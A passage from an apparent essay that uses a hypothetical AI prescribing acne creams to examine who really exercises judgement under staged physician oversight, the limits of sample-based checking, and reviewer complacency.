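It can be hard to say who is judging when an AI is involved. In a hypothetical example, which is not Varanini's own, a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

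Some of the most important judgements come before the first patient is seen. State officials have to decide that acne is a suitable condition to start with, and somebody has to draw up the list of treatments. These people will never meet the patients, but their decisions limit the harm any later mistake can do.

For the first 100 patients, the physician has the final say on each prescription, but approving a proposal is different from examining a patient with no answer in mind. If the first sixty proposals are sensible, the physician may read the sixty-first more quickly. For patients 101 to 500, the AI's decision takes effect first, and the physician can still correct it, but by then the patient may have been using the wrong cream for several days.

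After the 500th patient, a physician never sees most of the prescriptions. The physician who checks the sample is in effect judging the system, and a sample can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a serious error with one patient in a thousand, and the physician recognises every error on sight. The chance of at least one error among the first 500 patients is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If the weekly sample then contains 20 prescriptions, it has about a 2% chance of including an error, so finding one would take about a year on average.

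This may be acceptable by Attardi's test. Physicians also make mistakes, so the AI's error rate should be compared with theirs. A good record over 500 patients would be a reason to relax the checks, at least for common errors. Patients can also judge the treatment by seeing whether it is working, although they can't see whether another cream would have worked faster.

Varanini's account fits the later stages better than the beginning. Physicians hardly feel unequal to treating acne, so convenience is a likelier motive than fear. His worry about laziness is more relevant to the physician who reads the weekly sample, finds nothing wrong for months and gradually stops looking closely. An arrangement like this at least makes someone responsible for checking, which doesn't seem to have been the case for the staff with the tax software. The state could also add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions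 to the sample to see whether the physician catches them, as airports test luggage screeners with images of weapons.
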